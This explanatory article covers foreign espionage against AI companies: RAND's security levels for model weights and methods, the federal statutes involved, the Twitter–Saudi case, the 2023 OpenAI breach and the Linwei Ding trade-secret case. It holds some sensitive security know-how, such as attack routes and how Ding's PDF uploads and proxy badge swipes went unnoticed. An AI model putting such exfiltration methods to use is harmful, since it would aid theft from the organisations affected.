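# Foreign espionage concerns in Silicon Valley and the security of AI research

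## What spies could want from an AI company, and what the law calls it

Foreign espionage has long been a concern in Silicon Valley, and in the 2020s that concern has focused on artificial intelligence. Frontier AI companies, the few firms that train the most capable models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They hold technology that governments consider important for their economies and armed forces. American officials accuse China of trying to steal it more often than they accuse any other state, and the Chinese government denies doing so. Prosecutors have also charged people in the region with working for Saudi Arabia or Russia.

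The evidence ranges from jury verdicts to remarks by anonymous officials, and people use the word "spying" for everything it describes. But a foreign state values a copied file for different reasons than a list of engineers' home addresses, and American law treats obtaining them as different crimes.

### What there is to take

Model weights, the numbers set during training, are the target most people think of first. Anyone with the weights file and enough chips can run the model without paying for the research or training, and can retrain it to remove the refusals its developer built in. The stolen copy becomes outdated, though, as the company trains newer models.

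Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for training or running models better or more cheaply, can stay useful for longer than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes them as the capacity to build frontier AI, whereas weights give only the use of one instance. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which tunes a model on people's ratings of its answers. A rival that obtained the technique before it was published would not have gained a working model, but could have improved every language model it trained from then on.

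The same study cites an estimate that improvements in such methods halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a developer whose methods are two years behind, or three halvings, needs roughly eight times the computing for the same result. This is a large part of why the methods attract a state that American export controls cut off from the best chips. A training recipe is of little use to a thief who lacks the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, though the thief could still sell it to someone who has them.

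Even valuable secrets can be easy to leak. Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that an idea as compact as the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Rivals can also learn some ideas without spying. Once a company sells a model that reasons at length before answering, they know that the approach works and can start working out their own version.

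Spies could also want chip and data-centre designs. Training a frontier model requires many thousands of processors to work in step, and companies guard the layout of the chips, the network that connects them and the software that assigns the work. A rival state could use that knowledge to get more out of the hardware it can buy or make. The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, concerns material of this kind.

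Spies could also want to know about a company's plans and its dealings with government, such as how much computing it has ordered, what an unreleased model can do, and what the company has agreed to supply to the military. This information would show a foreign government how far behind it is and which technologies American agencies are backing, though it wouldn't help anyone train a model. Intelligence services have always tried to find out the same things about weapons programmes.

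Much of the most useful knowledge exists only in people's heads. A senior researcher remembers which expensive experiments failed, and companies seldom publish those. A foreign competitor can lawfully get some of this knowledge by hiring the researcher, which is easier in California because the state does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a rival. Employees may take their general skills to a new job but not specific trade secrets, and the two are often hard to tell apart.

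### The routes in

RAND's researchers have tried to list the ways an attacker could get at all this. Their earlier report on weights, co-written with the security company Irregular and summarised in Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, lists 38 distinct routes of attack. Their 2026 study lists 44. It adds six, including coaxing a secret out of someone in conversation and reading a screen over someone's shoulder, because a person can memorise a method but not a weights file.

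Network intrusion includes using stolen passwords, exploiting unpatched software, and tampering with the open-source code that AI developers build on. Model weights are harder to steal this way than a description of a training method, which can fit in an email, because the weight files are very large and a company can watch for big transfers.

Insiders, meaning employees or contractors who could misuse their legitimate access, don't need to break in. Some act for themselves, to start a company or please a new employer. Foreign services recruit others, and the methods RAND lists are traditional: bribery, extortion, seduction, and placing a candidate in a job from the start. Former employees are also a risk because they remember what they learned. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted twenty specialists, mostly around a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. The specialists put human intelligence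 at the top of their concerns, based on their judgement of what would work rather than a count of past cases.

Spies can also target the same people through physical surveillance outside the building. In November 2026 federal prosecutors charged Igor D'iu with following employees of the defence software company Palantir on behalf of the Russian government. *The Cold War has come to Silicon Valley*, an opinion article (Durns, 2026), recounts allegations that D'iu tried to photograph employees' screens in coffee shops and kept a notebook with ten of their addresses. No jury has weighed these accusations.

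The last route is distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Anyone with an account can collect those answers by putting questions to a public model. Distillation reproduces some of the model's behaviour but does not reveal its weights or training method. Calling it theft is more contentious than in the other cases because the company itself supplies the answers, often for a fee.

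Few of these routes require a state's resources. RAND grades attackers by resources, from a lone amateur with up to $1,000 and a few days to a national operation with the equivalent of a thousand specialists and a budget of up to $1 billion. Its experts thought even the amateur could use several of the routes, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and talkative former staff. A break-in at an AI company is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that a foreign government was involved.

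### Four offences

The federal laws people usually mean by "espionage" protect national defence information, and they don't cover most of what an AI company knows. Prosecutors use other statutes instead, four of them repeatedly.

| Offence | What prosecutors must prove | Maximum for an individual |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secret theft (18 U.S.C. 1832) | The defendant knowingly took a trade secret connected with a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, meant it to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and intended or knew that the owner would suffer harm | 10 years in prison |
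| Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. 1831) | The defendant knowingly took a trade secret, intending or knowing that this would benefit a foreign government, a body it controls or its agent | 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine |
| Acting as an unregistered foreign agent (18 U.S.C. 951) | The defendant acted in the United States under the direction or control of a foreign government or official, without first notifying the Attorney General | 10 years in prison |
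| Unlawful interception of communications (18 U.S.C. 2511) | The defendant intentionally intercepted, or tried to intercept, a call, an electronic message or a private conversation, and no exception applied | 5 years in prison |

Both trade secret offences first require that the information was a trade secret. Its owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep it confidential, and it must have economic value because others don't know it. If a company leaves its training code open to every contractor, the case may fail on that point, regardless of any link to China.

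The two offenses also differ in who must benefit. Section 1832 requires the defendant to know that the theft will hurt the owner and benefit someone else, as the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2014) explains. Section 1831 doesn't require harm to the owner and concerns benefit to a foreign state instead. Evidence that a defendant planned to start a business in Beijing or Riyadh can support the lesser charge, under section 1832. It doesn't by itself show that the defendant meant to benefit a government, and a private company abroad counts only if the state substantially owns or controls it. The state need not receive anything, however, because the U.S. Code's *18 U.S.C. § 1831. Economic espionage* also punishes attempts.

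Section 951, by contrast, requires no secret, theft or harm. In *United States v. Abouammo* (2024), the Twitter case, the Ninth Circuit traced the law to the Espionage Act of 1917 and quoted another court's description of it as a "catch-all statute". Even photographing a building, which is otherwise legal, can be a felony if someone does it on a foreign government's instructions without telling the Attorney General. Court disputes are usually about direction or control. The prosecution has to show that the defendant agreed to operate under a foreign government's direction or control, and a shared interest or friendly contact isn't enough.

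The interception law, often called the Wiretap Act, also applies whether or not a foreign government is involved. It covers phone calls, as well as speech in a room if the speakers could reasonably expect privacy. Under federal law, one participant's consent normally makes a recording lawful, so an employee who secretly records a meeting they are attending usually commits no federal crime, but someone who hides a recorder in the room and leaves does. California law is stricter and requires every party's consent to record a confidential conversation.

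### The Saudi case at Twitter

A case from an earlier generation of Silicon Valley companies shows how these categories apply in practice. It did not involve AI, but it is useful because the courts have examined almost every step of it, and because the foreign state wanted information about users and had no interest in the technology. AI companies also hold a lot of user information, including private conversations.

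Ahmad Abouammo, an American citizen, joined Twitter in 2013 to look after prominent users in the Middle East and North Africa. In June 2014 he arranged an office tour for visiting Saudi entrepreneurs and met Bader Binasaker, a close aide to Mohammed bin Salman, now the crown prince. At a meeting in London that December, Binasaker gave him a Hublot watch, which Abouammo later tried to sell online for $42,000. They also discussed @mujtahidd, a widely followed anonymous account that accused the royal family of corruption. Binasaker later emailed him a dossier on the account.

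According to the Ninth Circuit, Twitter's logs recorded that Abouammo repeatedly opened @mujtahidd in an internal tool, starting shortly after the London meeting and continuing into February 2015. The tool displayed users' email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, and an IP address can help to locate a person. In February he also viewed the private details of @HSANATT, an account suspended for impersonating a Saudi official. That month Binasaker wired $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account that Abouammo had opened in his father's name. Two more payments of $100,000 followed, in July 2015 and January 2016, after Abouammo had left the company.

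Nobody recovered a message handing over the data. The two men had used WhatsApp, which encrypts its messages, and the trial judge acknowledged there was no direct evidence that Abouammo passed anything on. There was, however, a great deal of circumstantial evidence. When FBI agents came to his home in Seattle in October 2018, Abouammo admitted looking at the account but denied sharing what he saw. He said the watch was worth about $500 and described money from Binasaker as a consulting fee. When the agents asked for paperwork, he went upstairs and emailed them an invoice. Its metadata showed that he had created it while they waited.

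Prosecutors say that a second employee, Ali Alzabarah, went much further, looking at more than 6,000 accounts in 2015, according to Axios' *Former Twitter employees charged with spying on behalf of Saudi Arabia* (2019). Abouammo had introduced him to Binasaker. According to the complaint summarised in the Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*, Alzabarah left the country the day after Twitter's managers confronted him and resigned by email on the way. He then took a job at a foundation belonging to Mohammed bin Salman. Prosecutors also charged Ahmed Almutairi, the alleged go-between. In 2019 they believed that he and Alzabarah were in Saudi Arabia. Neither has stood trial, so the charges remain allegations.

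Abouammo stood trial in San Francisco in 2022. The jury convicted him on six counts: one of acting as an unregistered foreign agent under section 951, one of conspiracy to commit fraud, one of fraud, two of money laundering and one of falsifying a record to obstruct an investigation. It acquitted him on five other fraud counts. Prosecutors did not charge him with a trade secret offence, or with interception, since he had read stored account records rather than intercepted messages. Of the four offences, only section 951 fitted his conduct. The fraud counts were based on his breaking his duty to his employer for money.

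Abouammo argued on appeal that he could not have been working for a foreign official, because Binasaker held no public office. The appeals judges rejected this in December 2024 because the evidence showed that Binasaker was acting for the kingdom and that Abouammo knew it. They added that Binasaker's 2015 visa application, for a royal visit to Camp David, listed him as a government employee. The law can therefore cover work for an aide who runs a prince's charity, which matters in countries where foundations and companies often act for the ruler.

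The same court threw out the 42-month sentence because the trial judge had used an outdated measure of the victims' loss, as Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Twitter Staffer Gets Sentence Thrown Out in Saudi Spying Case* (2024) reported. Abouammo left prison in June 2025. On 11 June 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the obstruction conviction because he had made the false invoice in Seattle, so a California jury could not try him for it. The other convictions stand, according to Star-Telegram's *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*. *Abouammo v. United States* (2026) sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit.

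Abouammo's offence was more serious than a prison term of three and a half years may suggest. At the sentencing hearing, a woman testified about her brother, an aid worker who had mocked the Saudi government from a Twitter account. She said the Saudi authorities had detained him for it and tortured him with beatings and electric shocks, and that he had since disappeared. The appeals judges did not connect his case to Abouammo's own searches, but it shows how useful an email address or phone number can be to a government hunting its critics.

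### The FBI's warnings

Few cases reach a jury, and officials usually describe the size of the problem by counting investigations. In July 2015 Randy Coleman, then the FBI's head of counterintelligence, announced that the number of economic espionage cases the bureau was involved in had risen 53 percent in a year, according to WTOP's *American companies warned of rise in espionage* (2015). The number of cases was secret, and officials would say only that it was "in the hundreds", according to The Washington Times (2015). The newspaper also presented the 53 percent as a rise in the number of hostile agents, which is a different claim.

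Christopher Wray, the FBI's director from 2017 to January 2025, described the scale of the problem in a July 2020 speech, printed in Mead and Wray's *The Threat Posed by the Chinese Government and the Chinese Communist Party* (2020). He said the bureau was opening a China-related counterintelligence case about every 10 hours, and that almost half of its nearly 5,000 active counterintelligence cases concerned China. He also said that more than a thousand investigations involved actual or attempted theft of technology, and that economic espionage cases linked to China had risen by about 1,300 percent in a decade. Wray said the threat came from China's government and Communist Party, not from Chinese people or Chinese Americans.

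In April 2021 Wray told senators that over 2,000 investigations led back to the Chinese government, as Defense One's *FBI Opens a Case on Chinese Activity ‘Every 10 Hours’* (2021) reported. By early 2022 the FBI was opening a new case every 12 hours, and The Washington Times (2022) put the number of investigations into the theft of information and technology at more than 2,000.

In October 2023, FBI Director Wray and the heads of the security services of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand met technology executives at Stanford University in Silicon Valley, in their first public appearance together. They accused China of stealing intellectual property on an unprecedented scale and warned about AI in particular. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the allegations groundless.

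These numbers are hard to fit into one series. One new case every 10 hours is about 880 a year, and one every 12 hours is 730, so the pace seems to have slowed between 2020 and 2022. Yet the number of theft investigations apparently doubled over the same period. Older cases may have piled up, or Wray may have counted different things on different occasions. A rise of 1,300 percent means fourteen times the starting figure, which Wray did not give. None of the totals counts AI cases separately, and the 2020 speech included wind turbines and corn seed among the targets.

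The number of investigations opened shows where the FBI is putting its effort, and it is large enough to show that suspicion extends well beyond a few famous cases. But it doesn't measure how much anyone stole. The FBI can open a preliminary investigation on an allegation alone, and the count rises when the bureau assigns more agents to the subject or more companies report suspicions. The count also excludes thefts that nobody noticed, so the actual number of thefts could be higher or lower.

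An arrest alone does little to establish that someone is a spy. The people Wray named in July 2020 included Hao Zhang, whom a court had just convicted of economic espionage for taking wireless technology from two American companies. They also included Qing Wang, a former Cleveland Clinic researcher whom the FBI had arrested that May on fraud charges. Prosecutors dropped the case against Wang a year later.

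## The 2023 break-in at OpenAI and the argument over how secure an AI lab should be

In early 2023 a hacker got into the internal messaging systems of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI did not tell the FBI, and the public did not learn of the break-in until The New York Times reported it on 4 July 2024. The article also ran in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). Two people who knew about the incident said anonymously that the hacker had copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology, but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models.

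OpenAI's executives told the staff about the break-in at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. They decided not to announce it publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They took the hacker for a private person without links to any foreign state, so they did not treat the break-in as a national security matter. They may well have been right, but a company is poorly placed to judge this alone, since the FBI can compare an intruder's methods with those in other cases.

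Some OpenAI employees feared that China or another adversary could steal the technology next. The episode also exposed disagreements inside the company about how dangerous AI was.

OpenAI has since disclosed other incidents. In October 2024 it announced that a suspected China-based group, SweetSpecter, had posed as a ChatGPT user and emailed malware to its staff, as Fortune (2024) reported. The company's filters stopped the emails before they reached anyone's work account. The Chinese government has repeatedly denied such accusations. In August 2026 members of Congress complained about a more recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI projects. OpenAI had published some information about it, but the *Oversight letter to OpenAI* (2026) from Rep. Casar's office criticised OpenAI for taking several days to detect the incident and for not releasing the logs.

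### Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

The best-known critic of OpenAI's security was Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked there on preventing future AI systems from causing serious harm. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarised the account he gave in a June 2024 podcast interview. He said he had written an internal memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to keep foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets, and that colleagues and some of the leadership mostly found it helpful. A few weeks later, after what he called a major security incident, he sent the memo to a couple of board members, and the human resources department gave him an official warning. According to Futurism's *Puppet Masters*, he said the department had called the memo, which warned of theft by the Chinese Communist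 Party, "racist" and "unconstructive".

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024, saying he had shared a sensitive document about safety and security with outside researchers. He replied that he had removed anything sensitive and that colleagues often shared such drafts. He said the line OpenAI objected to was about planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks, by 2027 or 2028. He pointed out that OpenAI had already published a similar timetable. He also said the company had told him he would have received a warning instead of losing his job if not for the memo.

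OpenAI denies this. Its spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told The New York Times that his security concerns "did not lead to his separation" and that the company disagreed with his description of its security. She added that OpenAI had dealt with the 2023 break-in and told its board before he joined. This conflicts with his account, in which the incident came after he had written the memo as an employee. He may have meant a different incident, although the newspaper treated the two as the same. Outsiders have only his and OpenAI's accounts of why he was dismissed, and both have a stake in the dispute.

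Aschenbrenner made the wider argument that same month in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays with a chapter called *Lock Down the Labs*. He expected AI systems to become capable of doing AI research within a few years. He argued that once China's leaders understood what that meant, their intelligence services would spend billions of dollars to get into American companies, whose security was fit for an ordinary start-up.

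His evidence that states can do this is strong. Intelligence services have taken over phones knowing only their numbers, broken into a nuclear programme that had no internet connection, and copied 22 million American security clearance files. His evidence about the AI companies is more mixed. Some of it is gossip about what researchers say at parties in San Francisco. The best of it is Google DeepMind's own safety framework, which by his reading placed the company's security at the lowest of five levels.

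Others have made stronger claims on less evidence. Aschenbrenner quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was downloading American AI research every night. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo later told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at major AI companies thought Chinese intelligence had probably already got into the companies. Those experts know their own systems, but Kokotajlo was reporting their suspicion second-hand.

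Aschenbrenner predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, but it's hard to say whether he was right, because a successful thief has reason to hide the theft and a Chinese company that catches up may have done so through its own work. He also gained a financial stake in his broader forecast by turning his essays into the investment thesis of a hedge fund, as Fortune (2025) reported.

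He proposed that AI companies start by copying quantitative trading firms. People at these firms had told him that an hour's conversation could give away their firm's advantage, yet the firms keep their secrets. He estimated that only dozens of people at an AI company needed the full details of a given breakthrough, while thousands had access. Stopping a determined state, he argued, would later require the government's help with vetting staff and guarding data centres.

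Critics objected that these security measures would slow research. Aschenbrenner answered that a company that accepts a 10 percent slowdown alone may lose to its competitors, but the United States would be better off if every company accepted it. He argued that the country would have a bigger lead working at 90 percent of the current pace and keeping the results secret than working at full speed and having everything stolen. This comparison favours his side too much, because it assumes perfect security in one case and total theft in the other. If the measures stop only some leaks, or if thieves would have taken only some of the secrets, the slowdown may reduce the country's lead by more than the added security increases it.

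### RAND's five levels of security

Aschenbrenner recommended *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, as the best public guide to what protection would require. The report is based on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It defines five levels of security, one for each class of attacker, and each level includes the measures of those below it.

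| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their resources | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, encryption, access logs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, security reviews by outsiders |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with access | A restricted program for reaching the weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
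| 4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers of defence |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers of defence |

The most capable states can run more than 100 operations of the fourth class in a year but only a handful of the fifth. A company may therefore face an operation of the fourth class without being any government's main target. Repeated attempts also make success more likely. Twenty independent attempts, each with a one in twenty chance of success, have a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

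The 38 routes of attack fall into nine groups, from running unauthorised code to armed break-ins. Attackers have already used the great majority of the routes somewhere. Strong defences against one group don't protect against another, and the weak point may be outside the company. The break-in at the password manager LastPass began on an employee's home computer, through a flaw in media software that the software's maker had fixed more than two years earlier. Eight of the routes are probably feasible only for the two state-level classes of attacker.

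A limit on how fast data can leave a server shows why the fourth level demands so much more than the third. A frontier model's weights can fill a terabyte or more. Suppose a company keeps them on a server that staff can reach only through a small program that takes in questions, sends out answers, and limits output to 100 kilobytes a second. That is enough for more than 15,000 words a second, but copying one terabyte would take about 116 days, which gives the company time to notice.

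If a criminal group then steals an engineer's password, it can put questions to the model, but the program gives it no way to read the weights file. If the group also has a zero-day, a software flaw that the program's makers don't yet know about, it could get past the program. But the third level requires a second, independent layer of defence, so the group would need another way through.

A leading state service may have a stock of zero-days, collected over years for many operations. It can use one against each layer, take control of the server and turn off the cap, which is only software. Copying the file at one gigabyte a second would then take 17 minutes. The fourth level therefore puts the cap in the hardware, which is much harder to change remotely.

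RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and very disruptive. Part of the difficulty is that a company with many customers runs many copies of its model. A thief who controlled a hundred of the capped servers and copied a different part of the file from each could collect the terabyte in little more than a day.

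The fifth level would change how the whole company works. Except for the copies that serve customers, the weights would be kept on a network with no outside connection, and even approved staff could not take large amounts of data out of the room. The company would make its own hardware and software or buy them from extremely reliable suppliers. Engineers could not plug an outside device into a critical system to find out why it had failed.

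RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach this level. Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, and companies need an internet connection to serve customers. They would probably also need help from national security agencies. The experts disagreed most about this level. Some believed the third level was enough against any attacker, while others believed no defence would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The levels are therefore a summary of informed opinion, and nobody has tested the upper ones against a real intelligence service.

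Later assessments have mostly supported the view that the fifth security level is hard to reach. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) argued that keeping model weights from foreign adversaries would take unprecedented security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warned that parts from the existing supply chain could carry hidden Chinese devices into data centres, and that moving production to the United States would take years. A forum post, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, put most companies at the second or third level and estimated that reaching the fifth could take five years of research and development. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out 43 requirements for the fifth level, with a target of 2028 or 2029. It begins with buildings, hardware and staff because these take longest to arrange.

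RAND's attacker classes are more outdated, because they assume that a capable attack needs skilled people. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with humans at hacking tasks and found that the AI available in April 2026 made hacking much more accessible to non-experts than the language models of 2025 had. In an earlier RAND study, AI assistance had made no statistically significant difference to participants' results. An amateur with $1,000 may now manage attacks that used to require a professional, so a company at the first or second level is safe from fewer people than the table suggests.

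The same finding implies that a stolen model could now do more harm. In 2024 Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, said that the theft of her company's latest model would probably not be hugely harmful to society. That was a reasonable view of the models of the time, but it doesn't apply to models that can help a novice break into computers.

### Weights or methods

RAND chose to study weights for two reasons. First, they contain the result of everything a company spends on a model. Estimates put the cost of training at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost less than a cent per thousand words. Second, companies have a better chance of protecting weights than a model's design. The weights file can stay in a few places, and most staff can use the model without reading the file, whereas many researchers and engineers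 have to know the design.

Aschenbrenner thought algorithmic secrets were the more urgent problem. He argued that a stolen copy of GPT-4 would not help China much, but the methods that companies were developing in 2024 would go into every later model. He estimated that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold each year, or about tenfold over two years and a hundredfold over four. American export controls on chips raised Chinese companies' computing costs perhaps threefold, so one year's worth of leaked methods could cancel their effect.

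His threefold figure is consistent with the eight-month halving that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. The comparison with export controls is weaker because it assumes that a thief would get all of a year's improvements, could make them work on different hardware, and would not have discovered any of them independently.

How serious the 2023 break-in was depends on whether model weights or research methods matter most. The hacker never reached the systems that held OpenAI's weights, so the company lost little if weights matter most. But the hacker did get into a forum where researchers discussed their newest work, which is one of the best places to steal methods. If those matter most, the size of the loss depends on how much detail employees had posted there.

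In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND published five levels of security for methods. These build on the earlier levels for weights, partly because someone who has a model's weights can work out some of the methods behind it. A company can still aim for different levels, such as the fourth for its weights and the second for its methods.

Their main tool is compartmentalisation, or giving each employee access only to what their work requires. At the second level, employees informally limit sensitive research to the teams that use it. The third level adds codenamed projects, each with its own list of authorised people and confidentiality agreement. At the fourth, encryption separates the projects, and employees must report personal relationships and follow strict rules on foreign travel. The fifth level bans remote work on protected methods and stops anyone from working on more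 than one of the most sensitive projects. It may also require employees to live on site.

These rules could seriously harm research, because good ideas often come from combining work in different areas. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that strong protection against the most capable attackers was necessary and expensive, but they disagreed about when a secret was worth the expense. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a 2025 forum post, emphasised that tighter security can also slow work on making AI safe.

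### How much time a theft buys

Another objection to costly security is that a thief gains only a few months. The growth rates that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite give this some support. Methods improve about threefold a year and the computing used to train frontier models grows about fivefold, which together make about fifteenfold progress a year. At that pace, a stolen method that triples efficiency saves about five months. But a developer that can't get more chips advances only through better methods, so the same secret saves it a full year.

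These are averages, and some methods keep their value for years while others lose it within weeks. Rivals may also find a method themselves. The Chinese company DeepSeek released models that competed with leading American ones on several tests, reportedly using about a tenth of the computing power. Distillation helps explain this, but so do DeepSeek's own innovations, which show that a Chinese company can develop some valuable methods without stealing them.

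In *Peter Jordan's quick takes*, a set of short forum posts, Jordan questioned whether better security is desirable. He argued that if anyone could easily steal any model, training one would bring no profit or military advantage, so nobody would invest much in it. Strong security could therefore speed up the race to build more powerful AI. But he was describing an extreme case, and companies have invested heavily in training despite the security weaknesses that RAND and others describe.

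Aschenbrenner had several replies to the claim that theft saves a rival only months. China might build larger data centres than the United States, in which case equally good methods would be enough to put it ahead. Russia, Iran and North Korea could steal the same secrets. And a rival that stole the weights of a model able to do AI research by itself could run many copies at once and catch up even from far behind.

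He also gave an example of a secret that mattered for years. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish measurements showing that graphite could work in a nuclear reactor. The German physicist Walther Bothe then measured graphite incorrectly and had no published figure to check against. According to Aschenbrenner, the Germans turned to heavy water instead, which doomed their bomb project. But if Bothe had measured correctly, keeping Fermi's result secret would have gained the Allies very little.

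In his most important reply, which is about safety, Aschenbrenner argued that a country with a lead of one or two years could stop for six months to fix a dangerous system and still be ahead, while a country only a month or two ahead could not. On this view, a theft that saves a rival one year can do great harm even if the rival never takes the lead. The argument holds only if the leading companies use the extra time for safety rather than to get further ahead.

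## Linwei Ding and Google's AI infrastructure

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of stealing the company's trade secrets and of doing so to benefit the Chinese government. In August the judge threw out the convictions for stealing to benefit the Chinese government but kept the ones for theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied more than a thousand confidential files while building a second career in China. His lawyers mostly disputed whether the files were legally trade secrets and what he meant to do with them.

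### What the files described

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its data centres. His job was to make graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most developers train AI models, work efficiently. The job gave him legitimate access to confidential documents about the whole system.

The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) sorts the secrets into seven categories, which cover hardware and its software but not AI models or their weights. Three concern the tensor processing unit (TPU), a chip that Google designs. They cover the internal specifications of the chip's main parts, the machines and larger systems that Google builds from it, and the software that runs those systems. Two cover the machines that Google builds around another company's GPUs, and the software for those machines. The last two concern the SmartNIC, a network card that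 takes over some of the work of a server's main processor so that data can move quickly between machines.

These details matter because the chips have to keep exchanging results during training, and a chip sits idle while it waits for data. Some of the chip designs were also meant to give Google an advantage over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). A Chinese start-up would have struggled to get a TPU manufactured, but it could have applied some of the material on networks and software to other chips, which was closer to the business Ding planned.

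Published counts of the files differ widely, partly because the investigation grew. Prosecutors first cited more than 500 files, then more than 1,000. After the trial, the count was 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors called only 105 of the documents trade secrets, Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported. The "over 2,000 pages" in some accounts probably refers to those 105 documents.

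### How the copying went unnoticed

Google had a system to detect data leaving its network, and it logged employees' transfers to outside storage services. Ding started uploading files on 21 May 2022. He copied the contents of internal documents into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes into PDF files and uploaded those to a personal Google Cloud account.

Prosecutors said this method helped him avoid immediate detection, but the indictment doesn't explain how. A likely reason is that a PDF made from a note lacks the original document's name, history and confidentiality label, so an automated system has little to recognise. The destination was also one of Google's own services, so the traffic may have looked routine.

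On 13 June 2022 the chief executive of Rongshu, a young Beijing company, began emailing Ding with an offer to become its chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent nearly five months in China from that October and joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu. By the end of May 2023 he had also founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, to develop software that divides AI work among large numbers of chips. He did not tell Google about either company.

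Google had not noticed the main series of uploads by the time it ended on 2 May 2023. The company did notice a smaller transfer that Ding made to a second personal account on 2 December 2023, while he was in China. He told a Google investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and did not intend to leave. On 8 December he signed a statement that he had permanently deleted all the company's non-public information in his possession. He didn't mention the thousand files in the first account.

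Six days later Ding booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. He also downloaded the files from the first account to his own computer that month, and he resigned on 26 December. Around 29 December Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing in November as Zhisuan's chief executive. It then suspended his access, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, which had begun nineteen months before.

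Google's investigators also watched security footage from the entrance to Ding's building and found that another employee had scanned Ding's badge there on three days in December when Ding was in China. The employee told Google that Ding had asked for this. Google had an alarm that alerted its security team if someone's badge opened a door in one place while their account connected from another. Prosecutors did not say in the indictment whether the alarm went off.

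FBI agents searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight. Google had the evidence in its logs all along, but checked them only after Ding publicly advertised his new company. If he had been more discreet, he might have left the country with the files before anyone checked.

### From the first charges to the verdict

Prosecutors charged Ding with trade secret theft in March 2024. Fortune's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024) described a case involving two private companies, Rongshu and Zhisuan. In February 2025 prosecutors added seven counts of economic espionage, an offence that involves benefit to a foreign government. Each of the seven categories of secrets now supported one charge of theft and one of espionage.

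Ding asked the judge, Vince Chhabria, to dismiss the new charges, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Chhabria refused in 2025, ruling that the word "espionage" in the law's title did not add a requirement missing from its text, Courthouse News reported. Under that reading, a person can commit the offence without speaking to a foreign official.

But at a hearing in April 2025, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. In June he wrote that the claim that Ding was trying to benefit China, as opposed to himself, "seems dubious". The charges still went to trial because judges don't normally weigh the evidence at that stage.

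The trial lasted eleven days in January 2026. The defence said that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents, and that the company labelled confidential material inconsistently. If so, Google may not have taken the reasonable steps that the law requires to protect its secrets. Prosecutors had said in the indictment that only employees whose work related to the secrets had access to them. They also pointed to Google's guards, badges, login checks and confidentiality agreements.

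Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, told jurors that Ding had done nothing with the documents: he "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them". That argument bears on Ding's intent but does not defeat a theft charge, because the law punishes taking a secret for someone's economic benefit even if the plan fails. Prosecutors answered that the documents would have let him "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer.

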